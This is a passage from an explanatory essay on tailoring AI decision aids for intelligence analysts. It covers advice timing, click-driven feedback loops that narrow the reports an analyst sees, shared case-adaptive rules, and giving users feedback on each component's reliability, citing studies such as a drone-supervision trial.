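Two analysts may also get different help with the same report, which will be hard to justify to the one who gets the worse design by mistake. The people an analyst judges also have a stake in the design. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants rated black defendants more harshly than white ones in every condition. The researchers' measure of this disparity was 0.094 without advice, 0.152 with constant advice and 0.145 with selective advice, so most of the added disparity remained when the advice was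 better timed.

### How tailoring can narrow what an analyst sees

Tailoring has different drawbacks when it determines which reports an analyst reads. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a US research centre, has challenged researchers to automate a daily summary of new intelligence for each worker, in the style of the President's Daily Brief. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* warns that such a system may have to infer relevance from what people click on, which can create a feedback loop.

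Suppose a tool shows the analyst 60 reports a day, 30 about plotting by officers and 30 about soldiers' pay. She opens 60 per cent of the reports on plotting and 40 per cent of those on pay. The tool divides the next day's 60 reports in proportion to what she opened, so she gets 36 on plotting and 24 on pay. If she keeps opening reports at the same rates, the ratio grows by half each day:

reports on plotting / reports on pay = 1.5ⁿ after *n* days

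After five days, she sees 53 reports on plotting and 7 on pay. After ten, she sees 59 on plotting and 1 on pay. Neither her interests nor the country has changed, but she might reasonably conclude from her reading that the trouble over pay has passed.

Real recommendation systems are less crude than this. In simulations under a range of assumptions, such loops narrowed what people read, but evidence from real systems is scarce. An analyst's loop could also have wider effects than a shopper's, because analysts help decide what intelligence to collect. If she stops asking for information on pay, there will be fewer reports on it for any system to recommend. Her colleagues' reading may narrow as well if the tool treats her clicks as a sign of what they need.

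User controls are a weak remedy because the analyst has to notice the bias before she can correct it. An organisation could instead reserve, say, ten of the 60 places for reports chosen without using her clicks. The tool could also let her ask for evidence against her leading hypothesis.

The article mainly proposes having people rate a sample of the system's selections against the intelligence community's standards for analysis. Developers could then train a model to predict those ratings and use it in ranking reports, much as social media companies do with survey answers. The rating would take skilled labour, and the article does not specify who would supply it. If all users received the same selection, it would still need checking, but raters could check it once for everyone.

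### Adapting to the case and giving feedback

Adapting to the case avoids much of this burden because people can share one rule. If 50 analysts each make 60 decisions with known answers, a shared rule can draw on all 3,000 decisions instead of one analyst's 60. Nobody has to sort or profile the users. One such rule, suggested earlier, is to delay the AI's verdicts on hypotheses but not the dates it extracts.

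The gain from adapting advice to each case depends on how accurately the system detects its own weak output. Noti and Chen's trained policy correctly gave or withheld advice in 74 per cent of cases and raised the score by 0.011 over constant advice. A perfect policy raised it by 0.055. Better estimates of when the AI is wrong could raise the score more than the trained policy did, and would help every user.

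Jones and colleagues' experiments showed that outcome feedback can correct a person's general level of trust in an adviser, while a rule that adapts to each case helps with individual outputs.

Feedback and personal policies both require known answers. An organisation that has collected enough scored decisions to personalise a tool could therefore show people the scores before personalising it. Participants using Modiste saw after each question whether they and the support had been right, so they could have learned when to rely on the support even without a personal policy.

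If the organisation can't provide scores for single decisions, it can tell everyone how reliable each part of the system is. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervised four drones that identified targets. In some groups all four drones were always right, and in others one was right only 70 per cent of the time. Among people with a faulty drone, those who knew each drone's accuracy performed better than those who didn't. Those who knew also trusted the faulty drone much less than the other three, while those who didn't trusted all four about equally.

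The information did not produce perfect calibration. People who knew that one drone was faulty still checked the three perfect ones more often than people whose drones were all perfect did. But the design was the same for everyone and required no data about the users.

None of these trials compares personal tailoring, case-by-case adaptation and feedback on the same task, so nobody can say exactly how much an organisation would gain from each. But cost is a strong reason to start with a good shared design. Tailoring to groups makes most sense where the groups differ greatly and sorting people into them takes little effort. For example, an analyst who reads the local language should see the original report beside the translation so she can catch errors, but the original would only clutter the page for a colleague who can't read it. The organisation can sort them by asking which languages they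 read.
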